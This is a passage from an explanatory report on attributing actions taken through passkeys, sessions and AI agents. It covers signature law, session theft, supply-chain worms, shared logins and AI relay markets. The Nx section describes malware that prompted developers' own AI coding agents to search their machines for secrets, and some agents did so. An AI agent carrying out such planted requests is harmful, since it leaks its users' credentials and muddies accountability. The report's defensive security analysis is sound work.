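If an operator claims that her key was stolen, evidence other than the signature can help test the claim. The attestation recorded when she registered the key may show that it was stored in hardware and hard to copy. The company can also check whether she reported the key missing, where her laptop was and whether it had malware. None of this is conclusive, because malware can wait until she touches the key for a genuine request and use that touch to approve a different one.

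A claim that Mara was deceived is harder to test, because she signed the action record and not the image on her screen. The service should keep the text it sent to her phone and the version of the software that displayed it. These records would expose a misleading summary, but they wouldn't show whether a compromised phone had replaced the text.

If someone coerced Mara into signing, her signature would look the same as one she gave freely. Messages or witnesses might support her claim that she was coerced. Requiring a second approver in another place makes coercion harder, but it cannot show afterwards whether she acted freely.

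A disputed signature is also less likely to be genuine than a typical one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 signed approvals, of which the right person made 9,990. A signature picked at random is 99.9% likely to be genuine. Now suppose all ten victims of misuse complain, and one in a thousand genuine signers falsely denies signing. The company will receive about ten honest complaints and ten false ones, so a disputed signature has about a 50% chance of being genuine. A company therefore should not dismiss a denial just because its signatures are usually reliable.

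### Legal responsibility

Even if everyone agrees that Mara approved the deletion, someone else may be legally responsible for the damage. Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The company may also be at fault if it gave her hundreds of requests a day and no training. If the approval software displayed the wrong table name, its developer may share the blame.

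Otsuka and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They add that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. Ordinary negligence and contract law still applies, as Air Canada found with its chatbot, but it applies less predictably to agents. A useful record should therefore identify not only Mara but also the company that deployed the agent and the developers of the agent and the approval software.

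### Signature laws in the United States and the EU

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic signatures on records that companies must keep under its rules, such as a drug's test results. Under eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements*, each signature must belong to one individual, and nobody may reuse or reassign it. The organization must verify the person's identity before assigning the signature. It must also send the FDA a hand-signed certification, called a Letter of Non-Repudiation Agreement, that it intends its electronic signatures to be legally binding. The letter makes it hard to argue that an electronic signature is not binding, but it does not prove who made a particular signature.

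eCFR's *§ 11.200 Electronic signature components and controls* requires signatures that do not rely on biometrics to have at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Only the genuine owner may use them, and the controls must ensure that anyone else would need the collaboration of at least two people. If Mara wrote her PIN on her security key, a thief could sign alone, so the arrangement would fail this test. If she lent Omar the key and told him the PIN, they would break the rule on genuine owners, but the controls might still comply because two people had to collaborate. An agent that could operate her credential without help would appear to defeat the controls too.

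Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, an *advanced electronic signature* must be uniquely linked to the signer, be capable of identifying them, and make any later change to the signed data detectable. There must also be a high level of confidence that the signer can use the signing key under their sole control.

A signer can have sole control of a key that someone else stores. The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows an approved provider to manage a person's key remotely and copy it for backup. Who can make the key sign matters more than where it is kept. If an agent on Mara's laptop can obtain signatures without her, it is hard to argue that she has sole control.

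A *qualified electronic signature* has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from an approved provider, so an ordinary passkey approval does not qualify. Organizations can also use an *electronic seal*, whose key only needs to be under the organization's control. A seal on the database service's log would help prove which company produced the log, but would not identify the person behind a deletion.

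The time of signing can decide a dispute. Under eIDAS, a qualified signature's certificate must have been valid when the person signed, and a revoked certificate loses its validity only from the moment of revocation. If Mara revoked a certificate at 12:10, a signature from 12:02 could still be valid. A thief signing at 12:15 would want to backdate the signature to before 12:10. An independent time stamp can prevent this. EU law presumes that a qualified time stamp is accurate unless someone shows otherwise.

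### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires records to identify people only in narrow circumstances, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the logging requirements, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 26* covers deployers, the Act's term for organizations that use the systems.

| Provision | Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
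| 12(1) | All high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, with no general duty to name the user |
| 12(3) | Remote biometric identification | Logs of each period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result |
| 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Separate confirmation by at least two competent people before anyone acts on a match |
| 26(2) | All high-risk systems | Human oversight by people with suitable training, authority and support |
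| 26(6) | All high-risk systems | Logs under the deployer's control kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

Remote biometric identification means recognizing people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a camera with a database. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the system's user to be one of the two people, which makes the second check less independent than it might sound.

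Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to assign people to oversight, but not to name an approver for every action. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organizational chart is not enough evidence of oversight. A company should be able to show who the reviewer is, what they may decide and what causes them to intervene.

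These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain product-safety laws. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

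Many older systems may never have to comply. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system into use before the relevant date, later units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A coding agent that maintains an ordinary customer database is unlikely to count as high-risk, so even after the new dates, these articles would probably not require Mara's company to record who approved a deletion.

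### Privacy for the people in the log

A detailed record can help resolve a dispute, but a company could also use it to watch its employees. A manager could count Mara's commands, see when she takes breaks, or read the questions she asks an AI system when she doesn't understand something. If she expects her manager to read her questions, she may stop asking them.

The record can also protect her. If the service requires a signed approval for each deletion, a missing signature supports her claim that she did not approve one. This is a good reason to record consequential actions, but a much weaker reason to keep every prompt. The company could keep full records of deletions, payments and code releases, and only brief entries for routine queries.

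EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and countries may give workers stronger protection. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but this duty will not necessarily cover a log of how employees use an ordinary coding agent.

**Pseudonymous identifiers.** The main log could identify Mara as "approver-7f3a", with her name in a separate file. Even qualified signatures under eIDAS may use a pseudonym if they clearly mark it as one. The identifier should be random, because anyone with a staff list could reverse a plain hash of her name by hashing every name on the list. In a small team, colleagues may still guess who was working on the orders database.

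The company could require a security officer and an employee representative to open the file of names together, and record each lookup. This rule protects Mara only if the administrators who read the log cannot open the file alone.

Outside witnesses pose a smaller risk, because a chain head does not reveal the records behind it. Hardware attestation can still link activity across services. As a partial remedy, Ganesan proposes sending those services only a general assurance level.

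**Retention limits.** The company can delete old records without breaking the hash chain, because the formula above uses only each record's hash. If it erases record 412 but keeps *d*₄₁₂, the rest of the chain will still verify. Each record should also contain a random value, which the company erases with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents, such as "Mara deleted orders_old at 12:02:14", and check the guess against the remaining hash.

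Records of different actions need different retention periods. If the company had erased all its records after 30 days, it could not have answered the finance team's question three months later. It could delete records of routine queries after 30 days and keep signed approvals for as long as someone might bring a claim.

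## What attackers still steal when logins are strong

A thief who cannot phish Mara's passkey may still be able to act in her name. In a white paper for the FIDO Alliance, Weeden and Ho of IBM explain that criminals who cannot get past the login turn to the next easiest target, the cookies and tokens that services issue after it. Other attackers avoid the passkey by using an older login method or deceiving the help desk, or they run malware on the laptop where Mara is already logged in.

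| What the attacker uses | Link that breaks | What the database service's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| A copied session cookie | Session: someone other than Mara holds the secret | Mara's genuine passkey login, then more requests in that session, perhaps from a new network address |
| A copied agent token or API key | Agent: the program using the token is not the one that received it | Ordinary requests from the agent or account, with no new login |
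| A password or one-time code that the service still accepts | Credential: someone else supplied it | A successful login by the weaker method |
| Account recovery or a help-desk reset | Account: someone other than Mara now has a valid credential for it | A reset, a new passkey, then valid passkey logins |
| Malware on Mara's laptop | Action: Mara did not choose it | Requests from her usual laptop, address and session |

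Checking passkey signatures more carefully would not expose any of these attacks. In the recovery case, even the attacker's signatures are valid.

### Copied login sessions

An *infostealer* is malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and keys from a computer and sends them to a criminal. It often arrives with an unofficial download. In late August 2026, Anthropic told some Claude users that infostealers had copied their login sessions. Two-factor authentication did not help, because the site issues the session cookie after the user logs in (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*).

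The attackers used the accounts to consume the victims' Claude usage. In an email that Malwarebytes reproduced, Anthropic said a warning sign was usage limits that seemed to refill and then drain while the user was away. Anthropic ended the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorized charges. It also warned that any malware still on the computer could steal the next session in the same way, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*.

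Anthropic found no sign of a break-in to its own systems and did not disclose how many users the thefts affected, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026). The article also cites researchers at CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, who found criminals trading access to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Some resell this access through intermediaries for less than an official subscription.

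Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a marketplace that sold discounted, unauthorized access to more than 30 AI providers. OODA Loop's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* reports that the campaign behind it included over 35,000 attack sessions, mainly against AI systems that were misconfigured or had no authentication. The case is therefore better evidence of demand for resold access than of session theft.

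Resale also misleads investigators. If a stranger bought access to Mara's account and misused a restricted model, the developer's records would point to Mara, whose identity check was valid.

AI credentials are still a small part of what infostealers collect. Engenious (2026) reports that the identity company Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines and linked 555 of 44,791 web tokens, about 1%, to AI services. The security company Wiz, using a different dataset, found that AI platforms accounted for about 5% of stolen secrets and Amazon's cloud service for 46%, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026).

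Newer infostealers look for the login files of coding agents. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a Symantec warning about one of them. Another, WardenStealer, had infected more than 130,000 machines since August 2026, according to a SpyCloud count reported in InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026), though not every infected machine would have had an AI account.

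### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malware copied tokens and keys from developers' machines and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. Most of these secrets were bearer tokens or keys that worked from any computer, so an attacker could use them without getting past the victim's login.

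GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" attack* (2025) reports 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 repositories that each contained at least one. It describes the repositories as compromised developer systems, and other reports often repeat both numbers. Some victims had several repositories because they ran the malware more than once, and Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, so 1,079 is not a reliable count of machines or people.

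In a second phase, the attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. GitHub recorded the changes as coming from the victims' accounts. One clue that someone else had made them was that the attacker connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

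The malware also prompted AI coding agents installed on the machines to look for sensitive files. This mostly failed. GitGuardian found that the agents produced the requested list on only 95 of 366 machines, and that some refused because the request looked like credential theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way. The method still weakens accountability, because an AI provider's log would record a developer's own agent searching that developer's computer.

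A package can also steal tokens from the AI tool it is meant to support. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a 2026 case in which a package for OpenAI's coding agent took users' login tokens for a month. Two mobile apps with more than 60,000 installations also loaded the package. The download and installation counts indicate how many people it could have reached, not how many tokens it took. The package's author said that nobody had shared the data with third parties.

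### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It steals the tokens that developers use to publish npm packages, then uses them to publish infected versions of other packages those developers maintain. Anyone who installs an infected version may have their own tokens stolen.

The first wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, in September 2025, began with a phishing campaign and affected more than 500 packages, according to AlgeriaTech's *What Shai-Hulud 2.0 Did and Why It Matters*. Passkeys might have kept the initial phishing from succeeding, but they could not have stopped the worm from using the publishing tokens it found afterwards.

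A second wave followed on 24 November. DefendEdge's *Major Web Attacks* reports that a scanning program flagged 400,000 potential secrets, of which only about 2.5% proved authentic, which would be about 10,000. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) counts all 400,000 as compromised credentials. At the software company Elastic, an automated build pipeline ran the worm and published data to a public repository, according to Elastic's *Shai-Hulud worm 2.0 updated response*. Such pipelines use stored credentials and run without anyone logging in.

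In August 2026, a Shai-Hulud variant called ChainDrop spread from keyv, a widely used storage library. Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account and added malicious code to the project, which the project's own release pipeline then published. The worm used stolen npm credentials to spread to the maintainer's other packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports more than 400 affected packages, with over 1.3 billion combined monthly downloads. The security company Aikido found at least 868 affected packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

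The release record for keyv would correctly show that its usual pipeline built the package. To identify who was responsible, an investigator would have to find out who controlled the maintainer's account when the malicious code entered the project.

### Weaker logins, account recovery and help desks

If the console still accepts Mara's old password, an attacker who finds it in an infostealer's files may not need her session. The log would at least record the weaker login method. A company can flag any password login to an account that normally uses a passkey, but turning the password off is safer.

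Account recovery can also undo the protection of a passkey. If the console sends reset links by email, anyone who controls Mara's mailbox can take over her account. If it sends recovery codes by text message, anyone who controls her phone number can do the same.

A help desk employee can make the same mistake. Suppose someone calls Mara's company, claims to be her and says she lost her security key while traveling. If the employee believes the caller and lets them register a new key, the attacker no longer needs to steal anything, and the new key will keep working after the current session ends. Mara will notice if the employee removes her old key, but she may not notice if the employee only adds the attacker's.

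OpenAI's strictest account setting removes email and text-message recovery and prevents support staff from restoring access. An attacker can then no longer get in through a stolen mailbox or by deceiving support staff, but users who lose every backup are locked out. The setting also makes the backups a target. If Mara saves a recovery key in a file on her laptop, an infostealer could copy it.

The setting does not control how an employer's help desk replaces lost keys. An employer should therefore check a caller's identity as carefully as it did when it first issued the key, and notify the employee through every contact method already on file. It could also block consequential actions for a day after replacing a key, to give the real Mara time to object.

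### Binding a browser session to a device

Malware with enough access to a computer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, conclude that no software can reliably prevent this copying on any operating system. Google's response, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), makes a copied cookie useful for only a short time.

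1. After Mara logs in, the console asks her browser to start a bound session and sends a challenge.
2. The browser creates a key pair, normally in the laptop's security chip, and returns the public key and a signature on the challenge.
3. The console issues a cookie that expires after, for example, a few minutes.
4. To replace an expired cookie, the browser has to sign a new challenge with the same private key.

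A thief on another computer can use a copied cookie until it expires, but cannot renew it. Each session has its own key, so websites cannot use the keys to track Mara from one site to another.

The feature became available in Chrome 146 for Windows in April 2026. In May, Google turned it on by default for users of its Workspace office software on Chrome for Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of sessions that DBSC protects, but give no figure.

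Malware on Mara's laptop can still use the DBSC key stored there. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a working draft of the standard, acknowledges that any program running under her account could probably still request signatures. The malware could send commands through her browser without copying anything. But DBSC forces it to stay on her laptop, where security software has a better chance of finding it.

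The protection also depends on the laptop being free of malware when the session begins. Malware already on the laptop could give the console a key that the attacker controls, and the console would then bind Mara's session to that key.

Single sign-on creates another opening because many login providers do not ask a user who is already logged in to authenticate again when opening another service. Malware with brief access to Mara's laptop could therefore start a new session at the console and bind it to a key that the attacker can copy. W3C's draft proposes requiring the console to use the same key as the login provider's session. Google was still developing this protection in April 2026.

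Websites may also keep an ordinary long-lived cookie for browsers that cannot use DBSC. If the bound cookie is unavailable, Chrome can fall back to the long-lived one, according to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. A site that accepts the long-lived cookie alone would also accept a thief's copy. Weeden and Ho advise companies to choose software that can require bound sessions for sensitive applications. Requiring them would exclude some browsers, which is reasonable for a console that can delete production data but harder to justify for a public website.

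Key-bound tokens provide similar protection for applications and agents. The binding needs to cover both access tokens and *refresh tokens*, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens. Refresh tokens often last much longer, so a thief who stole an unbound one could keep obtaining new access tokens. If the Nx victims' tokens had been bound to keys in hardware, publishing the tokens would have done much less harm, but the malware could still have tried to use them while running on the victims' machines.

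### How long a stolen session lasts

NIST limits how long a user may go without authenticating again. Suppose a session lasts for a period *T*, and a thief is equally likely to copy the cookie at any moment *t* during it. The thief has *T* − *t* left, which averages

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *t*) d*t* = *T*/2

The table applies this to NIST's three levels. The last column assumes the thief gives the session to an agent that takes one action every five seconds.

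| Level | Longest time between logins | Average time left after theft | Actions possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days (recommended) | 15 days | 259,200 |
| AAL2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours | 8,640 |
| AAL3 | 12 hours (required) | 6 hours | 4,320 |

Moving from AAL1 to AAL3 cuts the average time left on a stolen session by a factor of 60, but the remaining six hours are still long enough to do great damage. In the second phase of the Nx attack, a simple script exposed thousands of repositories, mostly within about a day. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reports that attackers using AI have gained administrator access to cloud systems in minutes. Deleting a production table takes seconds, so an attacker could do it even with a DBSC cookie that has two minutes left.

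Short sessions are more effective against continuous misuse. Sysdig estimates that stolen access to Claude could cost more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, InternetUA reports. At that rate, a thief would spend about $690,000 in 15 days, $23,000 in 12 hours or $11,500 in six hours. Usage limits would keep most individual accounts far below this.

Shorter sessions also reduce the resale value of stolen cookies. If a criminal sells a batch a week after collecting it, about 77% of cookies from 30-day sessions would still work, but none from 24-hour sessions would, on the same assumption about when the theft occurred.

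The averages understate how long the thief has access if the malware stays on the laptop. The malware can copy the new cookie as soon as Mara next logs in, which gives the thief the full 12 hours at AAL3.

NIST also recommends ending idle sessions after one hour at AAL2 and 15 minutes at AAL3. But a thief using Mara's cookie can keep her session open, because the console counts the thief's requests as her activity. An agent working through her session can also keep it open while she is at lunch.

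At AAL2, a service may let a user resume an idle session with only a password or biometric if the browser still has the session secret. Infostealers collect both cookies and saved passwords, so a thief could use them to resume the session. AAL3 requires the user to repeat the full login.

A session limit may not apply to everything that began with the login. Some tokens can outlive the session, and NIST's *Session Management* points out that the console and the company's login provider manage their sessions separately. When Mara's console session expires, the login provider may approve a new one without asking her to authenticate. A thief who has copied the provider's cookie could therefore keep opening new console sessions until the provider's session ended. The console can prevent this by checking when Mara last authenticated and refusing a login that is too old.

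NIST notes that people find workarounds when they have to present their credentials constantly, so very short sessions can encourage unsafe habits. Short sessions also interrupt agents that work for hours through a person's session. It is better to give the agent its own limited, key-bound token, so that the person's session can expire without stopping the job.

### Canceling stolen access

An expiry date limits the damage from a theft that nobody notices. If someone does notice, the service should revoke the stolen access immediately, but revocation often takes much longer.

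In the Nx case, GitHub removed the public repositories that contained the stolen secrets. This made the secrets harder to find, but anyone who had already copied them could still use them. More than 24 hours after the removal, Wiz found that almost 90% of the exposed GitHub tokens still worked. Nearly 80% worked the following evening, and the figure fell to about 5% after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. More than 40% of the exposed npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis.

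Many victims did not know they had anything to revoke. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations, and most said they had not known the attack affected them. Similarly, Xcitium reports that over 60% of the npm tokens from the Shai-Hulud worm's second wave still worked in early December, more than a week after that wave began.

Services can respond faster if they share warnings, and OpenID Shared Signals is a standard for sending security events between them. If Mara's company found malware on her laptop, its login provider could end her session and signal the console to do the same. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator also subscribes to these signals and destroys an agent's keys when the login provider revokes the agent's access.

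This works only after someone detects the theft, and only at services that act on the signals. The login provider may have no record of an API key that Mara created directly at another service. Her company needs its own list of such keys and the programs that use them, so that it can replace the keys without causing an outage.

Anthropic told affected users to remove the malware before changing passwords or adding a payment card again. If they logged in first, the malware could copy the new credentials too.

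### When step-up approval helps

Step-up approval can protect the most serious actions even while a thief has a valid session. Suppose the thief asks the console to delete "orders". The console requires Mara's signature on that exact action, which the thief cannot produce with a cookie. If the request appears on her phone, it also warns her that someone else may be using her account.

Purchases are a good use for this protection. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* reports that attackers with access to Claude accounts bought gifts with saved payment cards. If each purchase had required a fresh passkey signature, a copied session alone would not have let them buy anything. Ganesan similarly expects that requiring a person to approve every package release would block Shai-Hulud.

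Step-up approval does not protect actions that are not on the list. The thieves who drained Claude accounts were sending ordinary prompts, and few users would agree to touch a security key for every prompt. A thief with Mara's session might also read customer records without changing anything. Limits on data or usage are more practical in these cases because they can stop unusual activity without asking Mara to approve each request.

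Some services ask for a fresh login and then allow any sensitive action for several minutes. If Mara authenticates at 12:02 to delete a temporary table and the service allows ten minutes, a thief using her session could delete other tables until 12:12. Requiring a signature on each exact action prevents this.

The service must also protect the approval settings. If a thief can add a passkey or change the list of approvers with only a stolen session, they can approve the deletion with a new key. The service should require a signature from an existing key to add a key or change these settings, and it should impose a waiting period before a recovered account can approve anything.

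Step-up approval is weaker against malware on Mara's laptop, which can alter the request shown on her screen or add a harmful request to those she approves out of habit. Sending requests to her phone makes it harder for the malware to show her a false one, but she may still approve a harmful request out of habit.

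## When people share, lend or sell their access

Phishing resistance, bound sessions and step-up approval all depend on Mara wanting to keep other people out. If she wants to let someone in, she can log in at the real console, touch her own security key and approve any request that appears on her phone. The passkey's check of the web address won't prevent this, because the address is real.

According to W3C's WebAuthn standard, user verification does not give a service "a concrete identification of the user". Two logins with the user verification flag set indicate that the same "user" performed both, but that user may be several people who share an authenticator. NIST also warns that a determined user can share any authenticator, including one-time codes and push prompts.

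An account holder might lend her login to a colleague who is covering for her during a vacation, split an AI subscription with a friend, or sell a verified account to a stranger. In all three cases, the service's records attribute the other person's actions to her.

### Ways to share a strong login

Synced passkeys are the easiest to share. Apple's *Share passwords or passkeys with people you trust on Mac* explains how to create a group of contacts who can all use the same passkeys. Only the group's owner can add or remove people, according to Apple's *Manage shared password and passkeys*. In the password manager 1Password, everyone with access to a shared vault can use the passkeys in it, according to a reply in the 1Password forum thread *Trying to understand how passkeys can be shared*.

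NIST notes that some providers promote sharing passkeys as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. A shared passkey still resists phishing, but the service cannot identify which of the people sharing it logged in.

A hardware-bound passkey prevents this kind of copying. It does much less against the other ways to share access.

| Method | What the service receives | Does hardware binding stop it? |
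|---|---|---|
| Sharing a synced passkey through a password manager | Valid signatures from several people's devices | Yes, if the service requires attested hardware |
| Enrolling a second fingerprint, or telling someone the PIN | A valid signature with the user verification flag set to 1 | No |
| Adding another person's key to the account | A valid signature from a registered key | No, unless the service accepts only keys issued to the account holder |
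| Handing over a security key and its PIN | A valid signature | No, but only one person can hold the key at a time |
| Logging in for someone else | A genuine login, then that person's requests | No |
| Reselling access through a relay service | Requests under the account holder's session or API key | No |

Physical distance makes sharing a passkey login somewhat harder. If Mara uses a passkey on her phone to log in on another computer, the two devices must be within Bluetooth range, which Google gives as one to two meters. A friend abroad therefore can't log in by sending her a picture of the login code to scan. But she could log in on her own laptop and let the friend control it remotely. Binding the session to her laptop would not prevent this, because the requests would come from that laptop.

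### Google Ads and shared agency logins

Some marketing agencies that manage advertising for many clients let several employees use one login. *Google Ads will require passkeys for sensitive actions from July 15* (PPC Land, 2026) reported that Google would require a passkey for actions such as linking accounts and changing who has access. *Explaining passkey* (Rijo, 2026) reported that from 5 August Google also required a passkey to create new refresh tokens for its advertising API through the user login.

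Google's *Use a passkey to complete sensitive actions* tells agencies to invite each employee under a separate email address. Separate addresses make the list of users more informative and let an agency remove a departing employee without changing a shared password. An agency that already uses single sign-on still needs Google passkeys for sensitive actions.

PPC Land described passkeys' incompatibility with shared logins as a technical limitation. On a help page, Google now calls it a deliberate security feature and says its policy disallows shared identities because they create "accountability gaps". Google also says there that passkeys can't be shared, which is true of a passkey that never leaves its hardware but not of passkeys in general. An agency could also break the policy by registering each employee's device to one Google account, since Google allows several passkeys per account.

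The rule leaves other shared access in place. People can still log in with a password and a second factor for everyday work, so an agency could keep sharing a login to adjust its campaigns. Rijo notes that existing refresh tokens still work and that service accounts, which programs use without a person logging in, are exempt. A connection that a former employee set up may therefore keep running.

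The rule may not stop someone from selling an account either. A seller could use a passkey once to add the buyer as a user, and the buyer could then register a separate passkey. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a site advertising Google Ads agency accounts for £5 to €300 as a way around country restrictions and fraud detection.

The main drawback for honest agencies is inconvenience. According to Google's help page, a new passkey takes between one and seven days to work for sensitive actions. This wait slows down a hijacker, but also a new employee covering for a sick colleague. Google is also testing a rule that blocks these actions for users with free email addresses, which would be a burden for a sole trader without a company domain. Security keys cost money too, though some agencies already use them. JumpFly's *Google Ads Is Tightening Account Security* says the agency's staff plug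 YubiKeys into their laptops.

### Relay services for AI models

Qian (2026), in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a market in "transfer stations", relay services that let people use Claude in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. The relay forwards each customer's request through an account it controls and returns the answer. Prices are usually 70–90% below Anthropic's.

Relays obtain cheap access by collecting free credits, buying other people's unused allowances or using stolen payment cards. Some divide one $200 subscription among several customers by giving each an hourly quota. Matt Lenhard found that most relays run legitimate open-source software designed to spread requests across a pool of credentials (summarized in Willison, 2026).

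Some of these businesses are small. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude that accidentally exposed its user count of 881. The service told customers it used free credits on newly created cloud accounts, and it charged 5–15% of the official price per token.

A hardware key offers little protection here, because the account holder can log in once and create an API key for the relay. The relay's customers never need to log in to the AI company. Their requests arrive from the relay's network address, and the relay's operator may be the only one who knows who wrote each prompt.

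Relays also put their customers at risk. Qian reports that relays can keep complete copies of prompts and answers, although claims that they systematically sell these copies remain unverified. Some relays substitute a cheaper model for the one advertised. In an audit of 17 relays by CISPA, a German research center, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical test, while the model scored 83.82% through Google's official API.

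### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

*Distillation* means training a less capable model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

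Anthropic later made similar accusations against Alibaba in a letter, which Reuters described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic then repeated them in *Countering misuse of AI* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek employees of evading its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

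| Company accused | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | Ten days in 2026 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |

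The two Alibaba entries overlap in time, so their counts should not be added. In the last entry, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as the work of Moonshot's Kimi model.

Many of the accounts in these campaigns used false identities or stolen payment cards, so the campaigns were not simply cases of people lending access. But they show that banning one account does little against a large pool. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

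### Markets for verified accounts

Identity checks make an account harder to create, which makes it more valuable to sell. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes how the security company Resistant AI made a purchase to investigate the trade in bank accounts that had already passed identity checks. Sellers bundle the login with linked accounts, such as email, and the documents used for verification.

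Similar offers now exist for Claude. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found accounts in the names of Indonesian residents on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription. The sellers offered no guarantee against Anthropic blocking the accounts. In a viral post, one trader claimed to have traveled 1,500 kilometers by motorcycle, offering villagers cash to complete identity checks. Nobody has independently confirmed any sales connected with the post.

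Drawing on informal conversations and desk research, Qian also reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to show that they are unique humans, provides a precedent. Traders obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

A recruited person can pass an identity check with a genuine document and a live face that matches it, so better detection of forgeries would not help. Persona, Anthropic's ID checker, analyzed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. Antipov reports that 76.5% of the attempts did not involve AI-generated images. The sample contains only rejected selfies, so it does not measure how many willing stand-ins passed.

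### Coercion and malicious insiders

If someone forces Mara to log in, she may be unable to call for help while that person is watching. Her company could give her a second PIN that appears to work but opens an account with little access and alerts security staff. This would not help if the attacker knew about the second PIN and demanded the real one.

A malicious insider may need only their own credential. PPC Land mentions an October 2024 case in which a Google Ads representative made unauthorized changes to a client's account. Individual logins can help identify such an employee afterwards, but preventing such changes requires narrower permissions or approval from someone else.

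### Making sharing unnecessary

Many people share a login because the proper alternative is slow or expensive. If Mara can give Omar a temporary role under his own account, he doesn't need her PIN while she is away. The service can limit what he may do, end the role when she returns and record each action under his name.

Delegated roles are also important for people with disabilities. Suppose Mara has limited use of her hands and an assistant touches her security key for her. A strict ban on sharing would take away her access. If the assistant has a separate account with permission to help, the company can record that Mara made the decision and the assistant carried it out. The assistant may still see confidential information, so the company has to decide what the role should include.

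Individual accounts may be costly for small teams if a service charges per user. A small team may also have only one administrator, with no colleague to approve sensitive changes. A service that wants to discourage shared logins should therefore offer inexpensive limited accounts and let these teams arrange for someone outside the team to approve such changes.

NIST considers device management effective against passkey sharing at companies, because it can keep keys on approved devices and sync services. It also gives an employer more power over the device, which is a drawback if employees use their own phones. Public services have no equivalent control, and NIST advises agencies to assume that members of the public may share any synced passkey.

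### Detecting shared use

A service could stop some casual sharing by limiting how many sessions an account can have open at once, but the number of sessions is a poor guide to the number of people. One person might have five agents working at the same time, while five friends who take turns would never exceed a limit of one session. A cap on total usage is more useful against resale because it limits how much access one account can supply.

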